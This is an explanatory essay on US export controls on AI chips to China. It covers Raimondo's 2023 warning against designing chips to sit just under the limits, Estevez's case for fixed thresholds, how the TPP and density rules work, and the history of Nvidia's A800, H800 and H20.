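# Alan Estevez, Gina Raimondo and the warning to chipmakers about redesigning chips around export limits

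## What was said in December 2023, and by whom

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which advanced computer chips companies may sell to China, chiefly to slow China's progress in military uses of artificial intelligence. The limits are technical thresholds, which officials call cut lines. Companies need a government licence to ship a chip above the line, but usually not for a chip below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the limits. Alan Estevez headed the bureau from April 2022 to January 2025 and reported to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary. Nvidia, the American designer of the processors on which most AI runs, had the most at stake. It met the first limits by altering its chips to fall just under the line.

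On 2 December 2023, Raimondo warned chipmakers against redesigning chips around export limits. She was speaking at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of officials, officers and defence executives in Simi Valley, California. If a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them [the Chinese] to do AI", she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She aimed the remark at Nvidia, as Martin reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023).

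Raimondo's warning was heated partly because Nvidia was already redesigning its chips around the limits for a second time. On 17 October, less than seven weeks earlier, BIS had rewritten its thresholds to cover the A800 and H800, two chips that Nvidia had made for China after the first round of limits. Nvidia promptly prepared three more, the H20, L20 and L2, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*.

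Raimondo did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*, she conceded that companies had traditionally dealt with export controls by designing to just below a threshold, but she objected to this method. "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," she said, according to Fierce Sensors. She wanted a "continuous dialogue" in which government engineers would explain to company engineers what a control was for. Asia Financial quoted her as saying that the government would tell a company that it intended to deny China technologies that can do "XYZ", and that the goal was "no AI special sauce in your chip". The company would then be expected to respect that aim as well as the threshold.

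Raimondo knew that chip executives were in the room. She said some of them had been "a little cranky with me" over lost revenue, and she answered, "Such is life." She also told them that if American firms were no longer selling to China in ten years, the cause would be China's effort to replace them, not the export controls. Fierce Sensors reported this argument more fully than most outlets.

The other half of her message was for Congress. BIS had a budget of about $200 million, "the cost of a few fighter jets", and Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* reports her saying that the figure had not changed in a decade. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade publication, put the budget at $191 million and one F-35 at around $109 million, so the budget would not have bought even two. About 100 people at BIS worked on semiconductors. That staffing level matters for the threat because someone has to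 examine a new chip before the government can control it.

Nvidia replied on the Monday. A spokesperson told Fierce Sensors that the company was in touch with the government and, "following the government's clear guidance", was working on products that complied. Nvidia had designed its chips to clear guidance, but Raimondo had just announced that this would no longer be enough.

### Raimondo's sentence, not Estevez's

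Raimondo made the threat, though it would be easy to credit it to Estevez, who ran the bureau that would have had to carry it out. The Reagan Foundation's *Agenda* (2023) lists her alone in a half-hour fireside chat on the morning of 2 December, interviewed by Morgan Brennan of the television channel CNBC. Estevez's name does not appear on the programme. The Reagan Foundation's *RNDF Agenda* (2022) lists him at the previous year's forum, on a panel about the defence industry in the same morning slot and with the same moderator, which is a plausible source of confusion.

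Estevez did not repeat the threat before Congress that month either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittee Hearing Announcement* (2023) named two of his assistant secretaries as witnesses for a 12 December hearing on BIS: Matthew Axelrod, who oversaw enforcement, and Thea Rozman Kendler, who oversaw the rules and licences.

Estevez himself spoke publicly five days after Raimondo, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The excerpts in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Estevez at CSET* contain no threat against redesigned chips, and their tone is much milder than hers. He said that no company likes to hear that the government will "shave revenue" from it, but that most understood the reasons and would comply. "Companies are going to do what companies do," he said, which is to make profits for their shareholders, a system he said he supported.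 He called stopping China's military modernisation "pretty much an impossibility", but said the controls would make it slower and more expensive.

Estevez came closest to giving his own warning that autumn in the press release for the October 2023 rule. Descartes' *US Announces Stricter Semiconductor Export Control Regulations to Address National Security Concerns* summarises his statement as a commitment to keep assessing the technology and to act promptly when necessary, which is much weaker than a promise to act by the next day.

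### Estevez's case for a line

Estevez came to export controls after more than 36 years at the Defense Department, where, by his own description, he had been chief logistician and number two weapons buyer. He gave this account at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on 27 October 2022, twenty days after BIS issued the first chip limits. According to the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he called himself the country's "chief technology protection officer" and said he was not an export control lawyer. He said Raimondo had picked him because he looked at the job from the standpoint of national security, and that nobody had ever asked him to balance that against trade.

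One might expect such a man to be impatient with industry's wish for fixed rules. In fact he was sympathetic to it. What companies wanted, he told the CNAS audience, was "clarity and fairness", and he meant to give them both. By fairness he meant a single standard: if the government stopped sales at a certain level of chip, it should stop them "no matter who makes the chip". The companies he had heard from, he said, accepted the reason for the controls and asked only for equal treatment. (He had not been hiding from the others, either. At the 2022 forum, in the transcript that the U.S. Navy published as *CNO Participates in Reagan National Defense Forum Panel* (2022), he mentioned a trip to Silicon Valley to explain himself to firms that had lost billions of dollars in revenue through his decisions.)

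Estevez gave two answers at CNAS that bear directly on what Raimondo said a year later. A reporter asked whether he expected efforts to get around the new rules. Estevez said that of course he did, and that BIS would look for ways to close them off. Then Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, asked whether the limit would rise as chips improved and today's best chips became ordinary. Estevez ruled that out, saying he had set a floor and expected "to be standing on that floor". Neither Scharre nor Estevez discussed whether the government might have to tighten the limit because a company had designed a chip to fit beneath it.

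Estevez made his fullest argument for cut lines in March 2024, after the speech at the Reagan forum, when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Without a cut line, BIS would have to judge each sale by its purpose, allowing a chip bound for a hospital computer and refusing one bound for a weapons laboratory. Estevez said he could not do this in China. Under what American officials call civil-military fusion, the Chinese state moves technology between civilian and military users, so a chip's first buyer reveals little about its eventual use. With a technological cut line, BIS needs to know only what the chip can do. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, Estevez called this "way more effective" and gave two further reasons. Companies could see where the line was and "plan out what their business opportunities are". His enforcement officers could also stop chasing individual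 buyers, which he compared to whack-a-mole because a blacklisted firm can reappear under another name.

Raimondo had used the same comparison in December, and for the same purpose. Breaking Defense reported that she wanted to move from company-by-company restrictions to countrywide ones that deny a whole class of technology. She and Estevez agreed on this. But countrywide restrictions only solve the problem of disguised buyers, and sellers can still keep changing their products. Estevez told Congress that a visible line lets companies plan their business opportunities, which, whether or not he meant it to, described how Nvidia had arrived at its chips for China.

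A week after the hearing, Estevez allowed for more change in the rules. In his *Keynote Remarks, BIS Update Conference 2024*, delivered to an audience of exporters, he praised "clear lines based on technological capabilities" as more durable than case-by-case review. He also said that export controls "cannot be static" and that BIS intended to revisit the chip rules regularly. This moved somewhat away from the 2022 floor, though companies expecting regular revisions could still plan for the year. He has continued to defend the controls since leaving office, most recently in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

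### How fast Commerce can act

In Raimondo's sentence, to "control" a chip means to require a licence to export it. The seller must apply to BIS before shipping, and the government may refuse. Officials can apply the requirement to a product, as with the cut lines, or to a customer. They apply it to customers through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which BIS can restrict exports, as the former BIS official Cordell Hull explained in his *Testimony* (2023).

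At CNAS, Estevez explained that the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review licence applications along with Commerce. For some classes of buyer, including Chinese factories making advanced chips, BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant shows a good reason to approve. He disputed the common claim that BIS approved 95% of applications for China. He said the real share was closer to 67%, and even that left out companies that never applied because they knew they would be refused, and applications that BIS returned with questions and that were never resubmitted. A licence requirement can therefore work as a ban, except that the government can still approve applications, and can start doing so without changing the export limits.

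Commerce has two ways of putting such a requirement on a new chip. The much faster one is an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that a named product now needs a licence for a given destination. The duty begins when the company receives the letter. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first, so the requirement can take effect "the very next day" after officials decide to impose it.

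A published rule binds every company, but the process is slow. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), BIS issued the October 2023 rule on 17 October, held a public briefing on 6 November, put most of the rule into force on 17 November and took comments until 18 December. When Raimondo promised to act overnight, the public still had sixteen days to comment on this rule, her department's last correction. These dates don't include the time spent drafting. Estevez said in 2022 that his staff had been working on the first chip rule "for a while" and that it might be the most complex the bureau had ever produced.

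Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that officials who want a control generally have the legal means to impose it, but arguments between agencies slow them down (Export Compliance Daily, *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*, 2025). One side wants a surprise attack and the other wants no attack, he said, and they settle on "attack without the surprise", which leaves China time to adjust. If he is right, a commerce secretary who says "I'm going to control it" can't fully deliver on that promise by herself, because other departments will want their say.

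### Certainty against speed

Raimondo and Estevez were describing the same department's policy and wanted the same result, but their statements are in tension. A company that knows the exact limit and trusts it not to change will treat it as a design target and build the best chip it allows, because any performance the company gives up loses it sales. Nvidia had a lot to lose, since China accounted for about a fifth of its income at the time, according to *Broader US chip export ban puts firms in greater dilemma*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

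There is a good argument for Raimondo's impatience. The technical limits were a proxy for the government's real concern, China's ability to build powerful AI. CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* notes that by October 2023 BIS had concluded that Nvidia's altered chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS removed the threshold for chip-to-chip data speed that Nvidia had designed around. If a chip can meet a limit and still provide the capability the limit was meant to restrict, the limit is wrong, and it is hard to see why the government should wait a year to fix it.

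But the threat also undermines the clarity and fairness that Estevez had promised. Raimondo's condition was that the chip "enables them to do AI", and almost any modern processor can do some AI, so a company could not work out how far below the line it had to stay. Her proposed talks between engineers might have helped, but an official's explanation of what a control is for does not bind the government as a published threshold does, and the company would carry the risk of having misunderstood. The threat is also less fair than a general rule, because a letter to Nvidia binds only Nvidia. Unless BIS sends similar letters to its competitors, they remain free to sell a chip of the same strength, and there is no single standard "no matter who makes the chip" until a general rule covers them all.

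The two positions could be combined. BIS could keep a published threshold for everyone, use letters to stop a chip that plainly defeats the purpose of the controls, and follow up with a rule so that competitors face the same restriction. Companies would lose some certainty, but only near the threshold, where the government wants them to be nervous. The arrangement depends on companies believing that the letter will come quickly. A company that expects a long delay does better to design right up to the threshold and sell as much as it can in the meantime, and Chinese customers who expect the same delay have every reason to buy early. In December 2023 Nvidia had one precedent to judge by, the A800 and H800, which the government had taken about a year to restrict, rather than acting "the very next day".

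## The A800 and H800: caught after a year

Under the October 2022 chip limit, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set one for computing power and the other for interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Exporters calculated computing power by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but excluding traffic to memory chips.

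Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor, only just met both thresholds, and BIS had evidently set them with this chip in mind. The A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, about 4% above the threshold of 4,800. Its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The interconnect threshold made sense because companies train large AI models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep passing intermediate results to one another. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle and training takes longer, as Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023) explains. On that reasoning, a powerful chip with slow links was a much smaller worry. But a company could now escape the control by lowering either computing power or link speed, so it could slow the links and keep all the computing power.

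On 7 November 2022, seventeen days after the limit on chips took effect, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip in China called the A800. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found the specifications on a Chinese distributor's website. The A800's links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, and an analyst who saw the specifications called it a repackaged A100. Nvidia had about $400 million of sales at stake in a single quarter. It said production of the A800 had begun in its third financial quarter, which ended in October. Commerce had stopped sales of the A100 in late August, so Nvidia had some weeks' warning before the rule came out.

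Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not "be programmed to exceed it". The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so Nvidia could not simply slow the links with software that a customer might undo.

In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, the A100's more powerful successor. The altered version, the H800, had about half the H100's interconnect bandwidth, according to an industry source in China. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that Chinese start-ups building large language models could expect excellent service from those three companies.

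### The October 2023 rule

BIS closed the gap by dropping interconnect bandwidth as a test. The new thresholds, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), depend on computing power and on how tightly a designer has packed that power into the silicon. (In answer to one public comment in the same document, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate test. The control text itself contains no such test.)

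Computing power became "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is that of the longer number in the multiplication. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest total counts. The formula gives much the same result as the 2022 version, which BIS rewrote mainly because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning.

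The second measure was new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means dies made with fairly modern processes. According to CSET, a Commerce official clarified in November 2023 that separate stacks of memory do not count, so a designer can't lower the density by putting more memory beside the processor.

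BIS then drew two bands for chips that companies design or market for data centres:

| Band | A chip falls in it if it has | To sell it to China, the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 or more but under 4,800, and density of 1.6 or more but under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 3.2 or more but under 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait 25 days, after which BIS may refuse |

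Chips for other uses, such as gaming, escape both bands if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the exporter has to notify BIS.

For the A100, the TPP formula gives 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the new rule, puts the A100's die at 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. The A800 has the same figures because Nvidia had changed only the links.

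| | A100 | A800 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: computing power | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| 2022: interconnect, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Yes | No | Both thresholds |
| 2023: TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| 2023: performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 5.92, if TPP is 1,600 or more |
| Licence needed under the 2023 rule? | Yes | Yes | Either threshold |

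The H800, which had far more computing power, also exceeded the limit. According to Rhodium Group, Intel's Gaudi2 did too, though Intel had also cut it down for China, and the rule ended AMD's thoughts of making a version of its own chips for China. Estevez's single standard, "no matter who makes the chip", did apply in this case.

### Why BIS measured density

The TPP threshold already covered the A800, so the density test was meant to block the next redesign. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half, each half would have had a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, and a Chinese company could have bought two for every A100 it wanted. But each half would also have had half the silicon, 413 square millimetres, so its density, the ratio of computing power to area, would still have been 6.04 and it would still have needed a licence. The same is true of a third of an A100, with a TPP of 1,664.

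A chip with a quarter of an A100's performance would pass the export limits, because its TPP of 1,248 is below the 1,600 floor. The buyer would need four of them, plus extra boards, cabling and power, to match one A100. Putting the four on a single circuit board before export would not avoid this problem because, as CSET notes, exporters have to add up the performance of everything on the board.

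BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 without using density. According to CSET, this would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Older designs need more silicon for the same computing power, so density separates them from new ones. A designer could lower a new chip's density by spreading its circuits over a larger die, but this is expensive. In Rhodium Group's example, only 66 dies of the A100's size fit on a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts them, and 20 random defects leave 46 that work.

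The lower band, 3A090.b, dealt with small cuts in performance. If Nvidia had reduced the A800's computing power by 5%, its TPP would have been about 4,742 and its density 5.74, both under the top line. Nvidia could have shipped that chip freely if the top line were the only one, but the second band required it to notify BIS before the first shipment and gave BIS and other agencies 25 days to object. To avoid both bands on the same die, Nvidia would have had to bring TPP below 2,400, giving up more than half of the A100's computing power, when in 2022 it had given up none.

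Rhodium Group called this band a grey zone because companies selling into it risked BIS changing the thresholds again after seeing how the industry responded. Rhodium summarized the message to chipmakers as "don't even bother". This was close to Raimondo's later warning, except that BIS had published the thresholds and set itself a deadline to respond. Nvidia nevertheless designed the H20 to fall below both bands.

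### Estevez on the first parameter

Estevez explained the mistake in January 2025, in his last days in office, in an interview with Gregory Allen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). (The transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, is dated January 2024, apparently by mistake, since the two men discuss the coming handover to the Trump administration.) He said of the 2022 rule, "we didn't get the parameter exactly right", and a minute later, "we had the parameter wrong".

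He blamed inexperience. He had never made a semiconductor, and he thought hardly anyone on his team had either. After the first rule, he talked to colleagues in the Commerce office that subsidises American chip factories, some of whom had. He also spent a lot of time asking what makes a good AI chip. He asked people who build large models, at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, and chip companies, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the maker of the chips whose export he was about to block. He knew critics thought BIS was too close to the industry, but he did not see how else to learn. He did not say what any of the companies or colleagues had told him about interconnect bandwidth. Allen described the change as a move from processor and interconnect speed to total processing power, and Estevez agreed.

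Haste also contributed to the error. In the 2023 rule, BIS told commenters that it had consulted its technical advisory committees before the first rule, but that national security had required it to act quickly. It worked with them "extensively" on the thresholds afterwards. This is a problem for Raimondo's promise, because officials who act overnight have little time to ask engineers what they have missed. A letter stopping one named chip carries less of this risk, because officials don't have to devise a formula that also fits every other chip.

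### What the delay cost

BIS announced the new rule more than eleven months after Nvidia confirmed the A800 and nearly seven months after it confirmed the H800. Allen told the House subcommittee in April 2025 that the government had failed to foresee how quickly Nvidia could produce the H800. He said the delay gave China time to buy "large numbers" of them, though Export Compliance Daily reports no figure from him. A later rule could not recover the chips that Chinese companies already had.

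On 14 January 2025, Allen pointed out to Estevez that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had used H800s to train an open model that was competitive with Meta's on some measures. He linked this directly to the mistaken threshold. By then, the export limits had covered the H800 for fifteen months. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) recounts how DeepSeek went from obscurity to worldwide fame after releasing its R1 model on 20 January.

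The effect of the slower links on DeepSeek is harder to judge. BIS had judged such chips "nearly comparable" to the banned ones for training. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. If so, the interconnect limit hindered training far more than BIS believed. The figure seems high for slower links alone, though, since engineers can arrange training so that chips exchange less data, and Liang may have been counting other handicaps. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that earlier action could have prevented setbacks for the United States, but that Chinese firms would probably have advanced much faster with H100s. Liang's complaint that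 his problem was chip bans, never money, is consistent with that view.

Allen also criticised the delay in controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The government signalled the controls in July 2024 and imposed them in December, and he said Huawei used the interval to build up a "multi-year stockpile". The Institute for Progress puts it at one year's supply, which is still a large amount. BIS understood the danger of advance notice. In the 2023 rule it defended its short notice periods by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment, but buyers of the A800 had nearly twice that long.

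Estevez had given his side at CSIS three months before Allen testified. He expected export controls to slow China down while American companies moved faster, but he did not expect any of them to be "a dead stop". He compared himself to a man running down an alley and throwing garbage cans behind him. He thought China would always find ways round the controls and BIS would have to keep adjusting them. BIS's licensing work had at least doubled since 2010 on a nearly flat budget, and its computers were so old that employees searched some licence records by hand.

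This is a good answer to anyone who expected the first rule to be perfect, but it does not really explain the eleven-month delay. The A800's interconnect speed was public in November 2022, and Commerce could have stopped the chip without first publishing a rule, as it had with the A100 that August. Doing so would have meant telling Nvidia, within weeks of setting a "clear test", that passing it was not enough, even though Estevez had promised companies clarity.

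When BIS did act, Nvidia suffered little. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that its shares fell 4.7% on the day of the announcement, but the company told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was so strong elsewhere. It had sold the A800 for most of a year and could now sell other chips to other customers, so it risked little by again designing chips to fall just within the export limits.

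## The H20: below the line, then controlled, then released

Nvidia already had samples of the H20, a chip on which Raimondo could have carried out her threat, when she gave her warning. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described it and two lesser chips on 9 November 2023, eight days before most of the new rule took effect, and expected mass production within a month. They had thought the October rule closed every loophole, but now wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" and that one of the new chips ran language models over 20% faster than the H100, which the government had barred from China.

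### Within 2% of the line

The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* lists its speed as 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already includes the formula's factor of two, so the TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (148 × 16). The lower band of the October 2023 rule starts at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of this density, so the H20 fell 1.3% below it.

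A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 falls into the band if its density reaches 3.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the H20's density at 2.9 and the H100's at 19.4. Both figures imply a die of about 816 square millimetres, so Nvidia had kept the H100's full-sized die and left much of it idle. The idle area kept the H20's density below the limit. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, it would have had to notify BIS and wait.

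| | H20 | H100 | Does the 2023 rule limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | Yes |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | Yes |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | No |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 3.35 | No |
| Interconnect bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 | No |

The H20 scores less than a sixth as high as the H100 on the two measures BIS had chosen, but equals or beats it on the other three. BIS had dropped the interconnect threshold, so Nvidia could again give its Chinese customers the fast links it had removed from the H800.

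### Why memory bandwidth matters for inference

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch from memory the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed during training, and the stored intermediate results from the conversation so far. It does only a little arithmetic with each number, so it can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

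Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, works this out for a large DeepSeek-type model running on sixteen H20s. With 64 requests in progress at once, the chips do about 11 operations for every byte they fetch. An H20 can do 296 trillion operations and fetch 4 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 74 operations per byte to stay fully busy. An H100 needs about 590. Memory bandwidth therefore limits both chips, and the H20 can use at most 15% of its computing power and the H100 less than 2%. The H20 is faster by the ratio of their memory bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35, or 19%, which is close to the advantage that Patel and colleagues reported.

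The H20 loses this lead on work that requires more arithmetic per byte. When processing a long prompt or training a model, a chip can handle all the tokens together, so speed depends on computing power, and the H100 has 6.7 times as much. A million H20s have the computing power of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million.

Inference was a small part of developing advanced AI when BIS drew up the 2022 and 2023 limits, as the Institute for Progress acknowledges while criticising their result. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers also began to train models by having them produce many attempts and reinforcing the good ones, so a large share of training now consists of inference. These changes made the H20 much more useful for frontier AI, though Nvidia had not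 altered the chip.

### Raimondo nine days later

In one of two interviews on 11 December 2023, Raimondo told Bloomberg that Commerce was looking into Nvidia's three new chips. "We look at every spec of every new chip," she said, "to make sure it doesn't violate the export controls." Xie's *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue* (2023) also reported this remark. She also called Nvidia "a good partner", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia's AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

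Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China because most would be for commercial use (Cyprus Mail, 2023). She would not allow sales of chips with the "highest processing power", which would let China train frontier models.

This was a considerable retreat. At the Reagan forum, Raimondo had threatened to control chips that stayed below the threshold but still enabled China to "do AI". Now she was checking new chips against the published controls, and the use she wanted to prevent had narrowed from AI in general to training the most advanced models. The two statements are consistent if she meant frontier training all along, but nobody who heard the first could have known that.

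Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters. Jensen Huang had said the week before that the company would work with the government on "a new set of products that comply with the new regulations". Raimondo had also spoken to him about a week earlier, within days of her speech, and summarised his position as "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you." Huang was asking for certainty about the rules, which her threat had removed and her remarks on 11 December mostly restored.

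### On sale for a year

The H20 reached China in small batches in early 2024, with wider supply due in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000, below the roughly $17,000 that buyers were paying for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The site's reviewer thought the H20 was so much weaker than the H800 that Huawei's chip was "surprisingly competitive". Even so, an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* estimated that sales were growing by 50% a quarter. The Institute for Progress puts production in 2024 at a million chips or more, which would be worth at least $12 billion at $12,000 each.

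Commerce had still not controlled the H20 when Estevez left office in January 2025. The most likely explanation is that a chip with a sixth of the H100's computing power did not look like much of a threat if the aim was to stop China training frontier models. This is an inference from what Raimondo told Reuters about chips in general, not a reason she gave for not controlling the H20.

BIS did restrict high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, while Estevez was there. The limit covered any stack of memory chips that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But it exempts memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Huawei could no longer buy the memory for its own chips, while Tencent could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it. The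 exemption makes sense if BIS was chiefly worried about Chinese chipmakers, since nobody can easily move the memory from an H20 to a Huawei chip, but much less sense if it was worried about Chinese inference. By then o1 had been out for three months, and Commerce had known the H20's specifications for a year.

### The control of April 2025

Early in 2025, Chinese demand for the H20 jumped as companies rushed to run DeepSeek's models. In March, ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that American policy had concentrated on training and neglected inference. By April, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which the Institute for Progress estimates was about 1.3 million chips, more than China already had.

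On 9 April, sixteen months after Raimondo's speech, the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NPR reported the same day that the administration had backed off a crackdown on the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to a headline that the Institute for Progress cites. Five days later officials said the licence requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's notice to investors, says the requirement also covers any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government had in effect set a new threshold at the H20's own specifications, using the two properties that the 2023 thresholds ignored.

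Commerce also applied the requirement to AMD's MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. That met Estevez's demand for a single standard, at least between the two American companies with such a chip on the market.

The reason officials gave Nvidia was that Chinese buyers might use the H20 in a supercomputer, not that the company had designed around a limit. Since 2022 the United States had restricted chips bound for supercomputers in China, including chips below the export limits. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a few houses. The Institute for Progress calculates that some 2,700 H20s would reach this threshold, so the three companies would have to split their order among nearly 500 separate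 clusters to stay legal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) put the number at 4,550 chips. The lower figure uses the 74 trillion operations a second that the H20 performs in a shortened 32-bit format, while the higher one is consistent with the 44 trillion it performs in the full format. Even by the committee's count, the buyers would have needed almost 300 clusters, and companies do not normally divide AI data centres that way.

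The evidence that anyone had already broken the rule is weaker. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, and the Institute for Progress estimates that training the model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in less than two months. But the instructions in the code cover only fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adjusting a finished model, so Tencent may have done the main training on other chips.

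The government did not need a new law or rule to control the H20. The supercomputer restriction was already in force when Raimondo spoke, and the chip's memory and interconnect speeds were known. Commerce could have sent Nvidia much the same notice in December 2023, before Nvidia had shipped the chip in any quantity, although officials would then have had to base their case on what Chinese companies might build rather than on $16 billion of orders.

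### Promised licences and a trade truce

The indefinite requirement lasted about three months in its strict form. In mid-July Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume sales, and the administration promised licences. Fortune (2025) described the change as part of a truce in the trade war with China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the control a negotiating chip.

That is hard to reconcile with the explanation Nvidia had received in April. If Chinese supercomputers built from H20s were a danger to national security, a tariff truce did not make them less dangerous. The Congressional Research Service reports that former officials objected to this sort of exchange and pointed out that Washington had previously refused Beijing's attempts to bargain over export controls.

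John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 July. Moolenaar had strongly supported the April control. He asked Lutnick what had changed since then, how many H20s the government expected to allow to be exported, and how it would keep them from the Chinese military.

### How good was the H20?

Lutnick had said that China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" AI chip, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also argued that it was far from the best. They were right about computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip available in the United States, has a TPP 23.6 times the H20's. But Nvidia had designed the H20 to have a low TPP. Chinese companies wanted the chip for inference, and a ranking by TPP is a poor guide to how well a chip performs inference.

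Moolenaar rejected the comparison with American chips. He wrote that the test was whether the H20 was better than anything China could make for itself in large numbers, and said it significantly outperformed Huawei's products. That is too strong as a general claim. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives figures which imply that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, has over four times the H20's processing power. But the H20 is faster for inference. The institute's April analysis put the 910C at about 60% of the H100's speed, which would make the H20 roughly twice as fast as the 910C.

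Moolenaar's argument about numbers was stronger. Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Three Chinese companies had ordered more than six times as many H20s in a few months. The Institute for Progress thought Huawei might have enough stockpiled parts for about a million 910Cs in all, which was still fewer than the number of H20s ordered.

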